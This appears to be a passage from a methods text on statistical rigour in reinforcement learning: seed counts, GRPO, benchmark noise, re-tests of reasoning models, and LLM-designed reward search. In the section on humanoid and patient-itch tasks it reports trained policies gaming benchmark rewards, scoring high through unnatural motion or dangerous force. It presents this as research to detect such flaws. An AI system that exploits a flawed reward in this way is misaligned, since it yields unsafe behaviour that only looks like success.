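Researchers who train large systems object that repeating experiments this many times takes too much computing. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. At that rate, a hundred runs per game would take more than 20,000 days. Projects such as OpenAI's Dota agent are larger still, and repeating one 16 times to measure a 5-point gain would be impractical.

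Agarwal and colleagues accept that most projects will have three to ten runs per task, and ask researchers to report the uncertainty honestly and use statistics that make the most of the data. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* is stricter. It argues that a researcher without the resources for a sound comparison on Atari should run one on a smaller task, just as an animal laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research instead of a rat study.

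The second reply is right about comparisons, but we can't answer every question with small tasks. Pan and colleagues found behaviour in larger networks that did not appear in smaller ones. Settings that work well for short training also often fail in long training. Even a statistically perfect result from Cartpole may be uninformative about a system a million times larger.

Large projects can still produce sound evidence for a more limited claim, that something is possible. Patterson and colleagues call this kind of work a demonstration and distinguish it from a scientific study. If a single agent beats the best human players in hundreds of games, it shows that a learned policy can play that well, regardless of the number of seeds or the amount of tuning. Hundreds of games are enough to measure that agent accurately, and the claim needs no baseline. The original DQN work on Atari was a demonstration.

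A single successful run can't show which part of the system was responsible, whether another algorithm with the same budget would have done better, or how often training would succeed if repeated. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one run rules out only success rates below 5%. A second success on a new seed raises that bound to 22%, and a third raises it to 37%. These bounds assume that the team reports every full-size run of the final configuration, including failures.

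## Training language models by reinforcement when few runs are affordable

Few teams that train language models can run the dozens of seeds that a sound comparison may need. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine. A 200-step run took 11.9 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and a baseline run took 10.3 hours. On that machine, the 16 seeds per method that Verma needs to detect a 5-point gain would take 15 days, and the 99 he needs for a 2-point gain would take three months.

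### From one problem to one update

This kind of training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm reinforces the ones that score better than the rest.

Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, describe GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this. It calculates how much better each answer is than the others in its group:

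advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, with no discounting. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

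GRPO limits each update in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion. With a clipping range of 0.2, for example, if a token in a good answer starts with a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% does not improve the objective any further. A drift penalty lowers the objective as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

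Someone has to choose at least these numbers:

| Number | What it does |
|---|---|
| Correctness reward | Pays for answers that pass the check |
| Format reward | Pays for putting the answer where the checking program looks for it |
| Length penalty | Discourages long answers; many teams use a hard limit as well or instead |
| Drift penalty weight | Sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point |
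| Clipping range | Limits how much one update can change a token's probability |
| Learning rate | Sets the size of each update |
| Samples per problem | Sets how many answers the algorithm compares |

Sampling more answers per problem makes the model more likely to learn from hard problems. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 4 answers has an 81% chance of containing no correct one, compared with 44% for a group of 16. A limit on answer length can also leave a group with no correct answers. In *TLA-Prover* (2026), every answer in groups of four hit the 768-token limit and got the same minimum reward, so training stalled.

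Melo and colleagues report that teams usually choose cautious settings, with learning rates of 0.000003 or less and often thousands of answers per update. When the researchers raised the learning rate and made the batches smaller, GRPO collapsed. Their own method ignores the tokens most likely to destabilise an update, usually fewer than 8% of all tokens. It stayed stable at the aggressive settings and needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO did at the cautious ones.

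### When a small reward takes over

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the overall scale of the reward, but it can give a small term influence far out of proportion to its weight.

Suppose a designer adds 0.1 for correct formatting. On a hard problem, all 16 answers are wrong but 8 are well formatted. The rewards of 0.1 and 0 have a mean and standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if 8 answers had been right and 8 wrong. On a problem that the model never solves, formatting therefore counts as much as correctness does on other problems. A length penalty has the same influence when every answer is right, and it favours the shortest answer when every answer is wrong.

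Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids most of this. If that deviation is 0.45, the well-formatted wrong answers get an advantage of only 0.11.

The designer also has to decide what counts as correct. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to write programs under six versions of the reward. The loosest required a program to pass only the tests with very small inputs, and the strictest required it to pass every test. On hard problems, the share solved under the full tests hardly changed across the six versions. The looser rewards produced more programs that ran out of time or memory, while the stricter ones produced more wrong answers and crashes. Comparing only the solve rates would have missed this difference.

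### Which constants in a published recipe have evidence behind them

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give unusually good reasons for their choices. They spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on a recipe called ScaleRL, mostly comparing design choices on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Even so, some of their settings rest on convention:

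| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| A loss function called CISPO | Beat the popular DAPO loss by a large margin and a third option narrowly |
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | Tested with and without; raised the estimated final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Answers may come from a model up to 8 updates old | Best of the lags tried |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | Three options did about equally well; this one was marginally better and sounder in theory |
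| 12,288 tokens for reasoning | Chosen to make experiments faster; a longer limit tested later |
| No drift penalty | Follows other large training reports |
| Separate clipping limits for increases and decreases, in the starting algorithm | Widely used by others |
| 48 problems with 16 answers each per update | Stated as the set-up; larger batches tested later |

Experiments support the choices in the first four rows, though only weakly for the fourth because the options hardly differed. Copying other large projects is a reasonable way to choose a starting point, but it doesn't show that a drift penalty would have hurt.

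Ma and colleagues added four constants to GRPO, including a weight of 0.001 on a new loss term and a 50-step warm-up. They used the same four values in every experiment, so they did not tune them separately for each dataset, but a reader can't tell how many values they tried before choosing these.

Ma and colleagues took their competitors' scores from the original papers where the test procedures matched, so their lead of 1.4 to 2.3 points over the best comparable methods may partly reflect differences in tuning or equipment. Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL and four earlier recipes themselves. This makes their comparison better controlled, but they may have run their own recipe more skillfully because they know it best.

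### Predicting a long run from its first part

Short runs can pick the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each run and compare where the curves are heading:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches, M is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

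Suppose two invented recipes both start at 0.20, with B equal to 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.50 and makes half its gain in 1,000 processor hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 3,000 hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours the fast recipe leads by 0.35 to 0.30. They are level at 5,000 hours, and by 16,000 the slow recipe leads by 0.54 to 0.48. A team that stopped at 1,000 hours would have chosen the recipe that does worse in a long run.

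Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. They measured progress on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 answers to each, so the points they fitted had little noise.

This predicts the second half of a run from its first half, which is of limited use to a team that can afford only 300 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the levelling-off usually comes too late for most teams to see. It fitted this curve and a simpler one with no ceiling, and both matched the data almost perfectly within the fitted range. A small team's data therefore may not show where the ceiling is, or even that there is one. For maths, predictions were reliable up to twice the fitted amount of computing, but they were more variable for coding and planning.

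A successful prediction also shows only that a run stays on its own curve. A team has to train the same recipe again to find out how far apart two runs end up.

### The noise of a 30-question test

Many papers on mathematical reasoning report scores on AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year in the form the benchmarks use. For a model with a true accuracy of p, the standard error on n questions is:

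√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. The standard error is 20 points with 6 questions, 5 with 100, and 2.2 with 500.

Part of the 9 points comes from which questions are on the test, and part from randomness in the model's answers. Suppose the model always solves 10 of the 30 questions, never solves another 10, and solves the rest half the time. If a team repeats the test, only the last 10 questions can change the score, and the standard deviation between evaluations is 5.3 points. Averaging 64 evaluations reduces that to 0.7 points, but the uncertainty from having only these 30 questions stays at 7.5 points.

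Testing two models on the same questions partly cancels the effect of question difficulty on the difference between their scores. But repeated evaluations of one model, like repeated trials of one docking robot, do not measure variation between training runs.

### What survived a re-test

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested published models to see whether their claimed gains held up. They first measured how much a score could move without any change to the model:

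- **Evaluation seeds.** They ran nine models 20 times each and found variation of up to 15 points on AIME. They describe this as a standard deviation, but independent answers to 30 questions can't produce one above 9.1, so 15 is presumably the gap between the best and worst runs. They recommend at least ten evaluations on small tests.
- **Decoding settings.** Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8.
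- **Prompts and length limits.** Leaving out the chat format that a model had learned lowered its score, especially for models trained to follow instructions. So did cutting answers short.
- **Hardware and software.** On five computing clusters, one model's AIME scores differed by up to 8 points and another's by 6. Some of this may be luck. If each score was an average of ten evaluations with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five would typically be 4 points apart anyway. Two testing programs gave one model the same score, but gave another 22.2 and 17.7.

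Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, repeated each test 30 times. The results varied about as much at a temperature of zero as at 0.7. In one comparison, the best prompting strategy beat the next best in only 77% of paired runs.

Settings can even reverse a result. Verma reports a trained model that scored 16.7 points above its starting point when it answered directly and 23.6 points below it when it reasoned first. He also reports two evaluations of one search model, each with 500 questions per dataset, that averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and he hasn't found the cause.

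Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested all the models with one procedure, using ten evaluations on the smallest tests and three on the others. These are some of the results for models that started from R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that had learned by imitating the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before reinforcement learning | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
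| Open-RS, three versions | 28.9 to 31.3 | 21.3 to 24.7 | 84.1 to 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

Open-RS originally reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but none was statistically significant in the re-test. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust gains. This somewhat overstates the difference, since FastCuRL was close behind DeepScaleR on AIME 2024 and slightly ahead on MATH500. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 was smaller, which they take as a sign of overfitting to AIME 2024.

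Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from models without that earlier training. One such model, Oat-Zero 7B, rose from 64.3 to 79.4 on MATH500 but barely improved on AIME 2025. The model maker's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9 on MATH500. The paper reports that one exception, Open Reasoner Zero, beat the instruction-tuned version on every test, but the paper's table shows it behind on one of the six, 31.6 to 34.9.

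All these evaluations used a single released model per method, so they don't show whether the DeepScaleR recipe would succeed again with another seed.

### Three seeds and five withdrawn conclusions

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing datasets and training schedules for teaching models to reason in Greek. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. This variation changed what they could claim.

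The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from a single run, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. For example, a model trained on 15,607 carefully selected examples had scored 69.5, but one trained on the same number of random examples scored 69.0.

Assuming a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculate that a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 seeds per version, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. These figures are very rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs. Those runs are consistent with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds needed to detect the largest effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400.

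All of this concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples. Because the paper also covers reinforcement learning, readers could easily mistake this for an estimate for reinforcement learning.

The low score also seems to reflect a distinct kind of failure. The model trained with the low-scoring seed failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. The three models differed little on other measures. They all reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long.

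One accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, did hold across 15 separately trained models that also differed in other ways. Comparing models this way is useful for a team that is already training many variants, because variants that share a choice can serve as repeat runs for that choice.

### Why other studies found less variation

The spread was usually much smaller in 2026 studies that repeated the reinforcement learning itself. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a new method on the same three seeds and reported standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points. The new method's gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on a small model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 on a larger one. *QLPO* (2026) reported standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points across three seeds.

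Both studies averaged scores over five or six tests, which hides some of the variation between runs. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 over six tests, but scored 26.5, 24.2 and 24.6 on AIME 2024. *DAGent* (2026) reports each of its three tests separately, with standard deviations of up to 1.6 points.

Averaging isn't the whole explanation. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to find items on a computer screen, starting all three runs from the same model and removing randomness from the evaluation. The runs' scores differed by only 0.4 to 0.9 points on each test. Runs may diverge less when they start from a model already competent at the task and use a tiny learning rate. The Greek study's format failures may also have made its scores unusually unstable.

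The small figures may also be misleading, because all of these studies repeated a configuration that worked, and three runs can easily fail to show occasional collapses. If one run in ten collapses, all three will succeed 73% of the time.

The amount of variation can also depend on the measure. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on AIME problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is right, and pass@256 the chance that at least one of 256 is:

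| Seed | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO | Pass@256, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 46.7 | 44.4 |

The variant scored higher on pass@256 with all three seeds, but lower on pass@1 with two of them. The main experiment used seed 42, which favoured the variant most on both measures. Results from that seed alone would have shown a one-point gain in pass@1 that probably isn't real.

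### What three runs can support

A team that can afford only three runs has the best chance of a sound result if it trains one recipe on three seeds and compares the results with the starting model. The starting model doesn't vary, so the team only has to test it enough times. If the gains are 5, 6 and 7 points, the mean gain is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 8.5. The team can then conclude that the recipe improved this model on this test, but not that it is better than someone else's recipe.

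A team that can do only a few runs could use one as a control with random rewards, which helps to show that the reward caused the gain. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos moved on to reinforcement learning, the share of answers in the wrong form fell from 24% to 2.5%, while it stayed flat in a random-reward control. That drop is large enough to be convincing even with few runs.

Comparing two methods with three runs is much harder. Suppose the team trains the baseline twice and the new method once, and the two baseline scores are 1 point apart. Two runs give such a poor estimate of the spread that the new method would have to win by about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the team instead assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in studies with less variation between runs, a lead of 1.2 points would be enough. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on a standard deviation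 taken from other studies, and the team should say so. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) used two control seeds to set a threshold and made no claim about differences below about 3 points. That is a sensible policy, though the threshold is based on only two runs.

Three runs of each method on matching seeds can support a modest claim about a difference. The small-model gains in *The Illusion of Diversity* average 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 2.6. How close the gains are in size matters as much as their direction. If two methods were equally good, the same one would win all three pairs a quarter of the time, so it isn't enough to report that no seed reversed the ranking.

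Three runs may also support one claim but not another. In *QLPO*, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is within the noise, but answers became 27% shorter on one model and 49% shorter on the other. *QLPO* rightly claims that answers became shorter and treats accuracy as roughly unchanged.

These designs leave no runs for tuning, so the team has to take its constants from a published recipe and fix them in advance. If it tried three learning rates and reported the best, it would be using its repeat runs to search for a setting. With fixed constants, it can report how well the recipe worked on its model, but it has no evidence that the constants were the best or that any particular one was responsible for the result.

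## Letting language models write and tune the reward

Runs in a fast simulator take far less compute than training a language model, so the designer's time limits how many rewards she can try. Since 2023, many researchers have used language models to propose and adjust rewards instead.

### One round of the loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of an actual search, in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button:

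1. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment. The researchers withhold the reward that came with the benchmark. The model writes eight reward functions as short programs.
2. An automatic check looks for coding errors. All eight programs pass.
3. PPO trains a separate policy on each reward for a million steps.
4. The benchmark measures how often each policy presses the button. The best policy succeeds 89% of the time and the worst never does.
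5. The search keeps the reward that produced the best policy. The model gets that reward's code back, with a record of how each term (such as those for reaching and pressing) changed during training, and writes revised versions for the next round.

All eight rewards came from the same prompt, and the code check did not show which would fail. Some of the gap between 0% and 89% may be luck, because the search trained only one policy per reward.

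*When LLM Reward Design Fails* separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the random seed on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between rewards, but only 0.3 between seeds. On continuous-control tasks, which are closer to moving a robot arm, variation between training runs mattered more. A search that trains one policy per reward can therefore discard a good reward after one unlucky run.

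### Eureka's claims in 2023

Automatic reward search goes back to at least 2009, but the early methods either needed very many trials or depended on a human-supplied formula. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write the reward from scratch. Each search ran for five rounds of 16 rewards, and each task had five searches, for a total of up to 400 rewards. Many later systems build on this loop.

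The Eureka paper reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, which the paper describes as a first. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one suite and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

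Eureka's comparison with human-written rewards used PPO hyperparameters chosen to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could use the task metric to choose among hundreds of rewards, while the human baseline was the single reward that came with each task. The result shows that a large search could beat a benchmark's default reward, but not that GPT-4 would beat an expert who had the same number of trials.

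Eureka's original prompt also didn't suit every task. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried it on a robot hand that has touch sensors and must keep turning an object without dropping it. None of five language models solved the task with it. One problem was that the original set-up adds a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the model writes. A bonus of 10, for example, is a small part of the total reward if the other terms add up to 300 in an episode, but nearly all of it if they add up to 0.6.

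Two of the models succeeded once they could set the sizes of the bonus and a penalty for failing early. The other three also needed a list of every variable's name and type. With both changes and the same prompt, Field and colleagues measured solve rates from 10% for Llama 3.1 to 84% for GPT-4o.

### Comparing six methods

By 2026 there were many such systems, each tested with its own model, tasks and training code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that represents 14 of these systems as settings of one shared program. The researchers compared six of them on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and nearly every search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds.

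REvolve, which develops several separate populations of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. RDA, which uses a vision-language model to judge frames from each policy's behaviour, beat it on the humanoid robots. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. CARD, which trains one policy per round, used about a tenth as much training as the others and did worse, though by less than the researchers expected.

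The ranking applies to versions of the methods that were modified to put them on equal terms. Eureka generated half its usual number of rewards per round, and REvolve had three populations instead of 13.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, by adding each to up to three base methods on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward
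- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- scoring rewards by task success
- including four turns of history in the prompt

All four are simple. If "clearly" means that a 95% interval lies above zero, 30 useless choices would produce 0.75 such results on average, so one of the four may be a fluke. Most of the others had small or uncertain effects, and nine tasks are too few to show that they never help.

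### Does revising the winner help?

Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards worked better than one round of 32. BIRD's tests of Eureka support this only for harder tasks. With the total fixed at 16 rewards, the number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 in one round did worst.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested which kind of feedback was useful. These are average success rates on DoorKey and a second grid task, KeyCorridor, with about ten seeds each:

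| What the model received | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, basic prompt | 58% | 31% |
| Revision with scores only | 69% | 12% |
| Revision with scores and a list of common mistakes | 88% | 71% |
| The same, plus warnings about the mistakes it seemed to be making | 98% | 87% |

Most of the gain on KeyCorridor came from the list of common mistakes, which is the same for every reward. The specific warnings may have added something, but the difference was within the noise. In a further test, the prompt for the first attempt also included the list and a full description of the interface. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences between a single attempt and revision stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A better first prompt may therefore provide much of the benefit of later rounds.

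### The same terms with new weights

Later rounds in the BIRD comparison brought diminishing gains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests this is because those rounds mainly adjusted coefficients.

The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own, using a distance that ignores shaping and scale. A distance of zero means both rewards have the same best policies. Random rewards had a distance of about 0.65 on the robot-arm tasks, while rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD had a distance of about 0.2. The average distance rose by at most 0.06 over five rounds and was almost uncorrelated with the benchmark score.

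The searches found better policies without getting closer to the benchmark's reward. This is only indirect evidence about coefficients, since a reward can gain or lose terms and stay equally far from the benchmark's. Later rounds may also have fit the reward to one learner, which would be reward overfitting. BIRD trained every policy within a group of tasks with the same algorithm and hyperparameters, so its results can't rule this out.

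If the weights are the main problem, an optimiser could tune them directly. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tried this in a racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), after running ten searches in which a language model chose both the reward terms and their weights. Three of the ten final agents finished higher on average than Sophy, Sony AI's champion-level driver. With new weights, nearly all the generated rewards could match the best one almost perfectly on recorded driving, so they mostly contained the right terms.

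The researchers then took the final rewards from two searches that had produced poor agents. They adjusted the weights until each reward closely tracked the best one, and trained new agents with three seeds each. The first adjusted reward produced better agents, while agents trained with the second finished higher but collided more.

A near-perfect correlation can hide this kind of fault because collisions are rare. Suppose two rewards include the same progress term, which varies between steps with a standard deviation of 1, but only one of them subtracts 5 for a collision. If collisions happen on one step in 1,000, the correlation between the rewards is still 0.99.

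Retuning can fix a reward if its terms cover everything that matters and only their balance is wrong. In this experiment it also required a good reward to copy, which a designer starting a new task doesn't have. Two cases are too few to estimate how often retuning would work.

### A published search of 24 configurations

The BIRD researchers also used the benchmark to develop a new method, and their paper lists every configuration they tried. Starting from RDA, they tested 24 versions of the loop, usually changing one design choice at a time, and scored each from 0 to 1 by its success on four robot-arm tasks. The first 23 scored between 0.17 below and 0.15 above RDA. They stopped after the 24th, which scored 0.21 above RDA.

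Stopping at the best result so far risks selection bias. The intervals extended about 0.1 on either side, so the best of 24 equally good configurations could come out roughly 0.1 ahead by chance. The 24th version also trained 40 policies per search, while the 22 before it had trained 24 to 30, so its new rule for choosing checkpoints may not account for all of the improvement.

Results on other tasks make the improvement more believable. The researchers named the 24th version ERA-U and made a second method, ERA-S, which ranks rewards with the benchmark's own reward instead of the vision-language model. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks. Both methods kept these places when the researchers excluded the four tuning tasks, and when they excluded all seven tasks used during development.

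The 14 remaining tasks came from the same four groups, so the test covers new tasks of a familiar kind. The researchers also didn't vary the language models. Excluding the one task that every method solved, an older method still had the highest average on seven of the other 20.

### Searches that see the benchmark score

Eureka is a supervised search, meaning it uses the benchmark's score to choose between rewards. An unsupervised search such as RDA has no access to the score and relies on another judge.

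A supervised search optimises the same metric that the researchers will report. Retraining with new seeds can correct for selection bias, but not for a flaw in the metric that the winning policy exploits. The final test therefore needs both new training runs and evidence that the search didn't use, such as results on new tasks, a second metric or people's observations of the policy's behaviour.

BIRD partly meets this standard. On the robot-arm tasks, most supervised methods ranked rewards by the same success measure used for the final score. On the other tasks, they ranked rewards by the benchmark's own reward, and the final score measured something different, such as forward speed.

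An unsupervised search leaves the benchmark score available as a final test, unless people use that score to choose between versions of the search. ERA-U did not use the score while searching for rewards, but its developers used it to choose among the 24 configurations. So, like a supervised search, ERA-U needed held-out tasks for a final test.

The judge in an unsupervised search may be unreliable. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues had no formula for good sportsmanship, so they had a vision-language model compare pairs of racing agents. The model agreed with people who knew the game on 74% of comparisons, close to the 79% agreement among those people. When it was given only video, without data from the game, it agreed with them on only 63%.

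A person also gave the system written feedback after each round. With that feedback, all ten searches produced a final agent that met the limits on collisions and leaving the track. When a language model wrote the feedback instead, only three did.

In the BIRD study, the vision-language model was worst at judging good policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for human raters. Picking the best reward in an unsupervised search may therefore get harder as the policies improve.

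### High scores for hopping backwards

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters, both authors on the paper, watched clips of trained policies to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated whether each policy completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, without knowing which method had produced the policy.

The clips included the 67 walking and crawling humanoids mentioned earlier. All nine that exceeded 75% of the benchmark's own reference reward looked unnatural to the raters. The paper describes policies that flailed frantically.

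The reference reward combines posture, speed and effort but doesn't require a normal gait, so policies can score well while moving strangely. To check whether the fault lay in this reward or in reinforcement learning, the researchers scripted two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and they earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies.

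There were only two raters, both with a stake in the study, so their ratings can't settle fine distinctions. Across all the tasks, they also agreed less about naturalness than about completion. But for the humanoids, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The researchers chose the clips to cover a range of scores, so we can't use nine in 67 to estimate how often searches produce such policies. It matters more that none of the nine high scorers looked natural.

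Some high-scoring behaviour was dangerous as well as odd. In a task where a robot scratches a simulated patient's itch, one policy also earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Designers who use a benchmark's reward to judge a search therefore need to check whether policies can game that reward too.

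In 2023, Ma and colleagues found that people can prefer behavior that scores lower. They trained a humanoid to run using a person's written comments on its movement instead of automatic feedback. It ran slightly slower than the version trained with Eureka's best reward, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

### Easy to log, hard to repeat

Automation makes trial and error much easier to record, because a program can save every prompt, reply, reward and score. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes a release of its prompts, logs and generated rewards, so anyone can train new agents on those rewards without calling the language model again. This tests whether a reward works, but checking that the method would find another good one requires new searches.

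*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that companies have retired some of the language models behind earlier methods, which makes those methods difficult or impossible to replicate exactly. Even the same request to the same model can produce different results. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending a hosted model the same request 50 times with a fixed seed. The first three replies each contained a different program, and only 18 of the 50 were fully correct. These programs simulated environments, but a reward written by a hosted model could vary in the same way.

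Repeated searches on KeyCorridor gave very different results. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reported 87% success over ten seeds in its main experiment, while five smaller reruns with the default settings each averaged between 35% and 71%. The reruns had at most five seeds each and varied widely, so luck could explain much of the gap, but all five averaged below the main result.

Automated searches also involve far more trials, and each extra trial is another chance to score well by luck or through a flaw in the metric. BIRD's main comparisons took about 1,500 searches, which trained roughly 55,000 policies and made about 200,000 calls to language models. Those totals exclude pilot runs and the 24-configuration search.

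Researchers still do some tuning by hand, but now they tune the prompt. Field and colleagues chose their task description after finding that simpler versions were unclear and more detailed ones introduced human biases. A log that begins with the final search will omit such trials, even if it records every reward the model writes.

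## Recording the tuning and judging a published result

A complete log of a tuning project starts with its first run. Few published papers include anything like such a log, and many don't fully describe even the final set-up. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured these reporting gaps in reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, where agents learn to defend networks, find software flaws or disguise malware.

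### What 66 papers left out

McFadden and colleagues started with 1,603 papers and kept 66, published from 2018 to 2025. All 66 applied deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem, and had either appeared at a strong venue or attracted many citations. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 kinds of fault. If they still disagreed because the evidence was ambiguous, they used the milder rating. These are the results for the four faults that most affect whether a reader can check a result:

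| What the paper should contain | Complete | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | 27 | 35 | 4 |
| Hyperparameters | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Results from several training runs | 22 | 6 | 38 |
| Evidence that training had levelled off | 19 | 19 | 28 |

The states were unclear in the problem definitions of 22 papers, the effects of actions in 18, the available actions in 14 and the reward function in 10. If a paper says that the agent earned reward for detecting attacks and lost some for false alarms, but doesn't give the amounts, a reader who guesses them may train an agent that behaves quite differently.

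The sample favours well-regarded papers and the ratings were lenient, so the field as a whole may well do worse. The distinction between complete and partial is unclear, though, and the two reviewers' first ratings of the problem definition matched for only 76% of papers. The overall results resemble those in autonomous driving, where only one paper in ten fully described its reward and task.

A paper could receive the rating for complete hyperparameters by listing only the final agent's settings, so probably far fewer papers fully describe their tuning.

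McFadden and colleagues also tested how much a single unreported setting could matter. They trained PPO agents to defend a simulated company network of 13 computers. Agents lose points when an attacker takes over a computer and when they have to restore one, so the best possible score is zero. Twenty agents used a baseline configuration, and 20 more used each of three variants that changed one setting (the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping range). After 2.5 million steps, the four groups performed very differently.

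Agents with the altered learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training stopped, so part of the difference may be in how fast they learned. The text also doesn't give the altered values, so a reader can't tell whether the changes were modest or extreme. The baseline is also unclear. McFadden and colleagues describe it as the default settings of Stable Baselines3, a popular software library, but their appendix lists six passes over each batch of data, and the library's default is ten. A paper should therefore print the values even when it uses defaults.

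### A record for the docking robot

Suppose the docking robot's team logs its work from the beginning. The record starts with every version of the reward (all the details here are invented):

| Version | Reward | Reason for the change | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per metre gained, 10 for docking, −5 per collision, −0.01 per step | First guess | 6 | Docked, but slowly |
| 2 | Time penalty raised to 0.05 | The robot seemed slow | 3 | Bumped the chair in nearly every trial |
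| 3 | Time penalty back to 0.01, collision penalty raised to 10 | The team would accept 1,000 steps of delay to avoid a collision | 5 | Stopped short of the dock in two runs |
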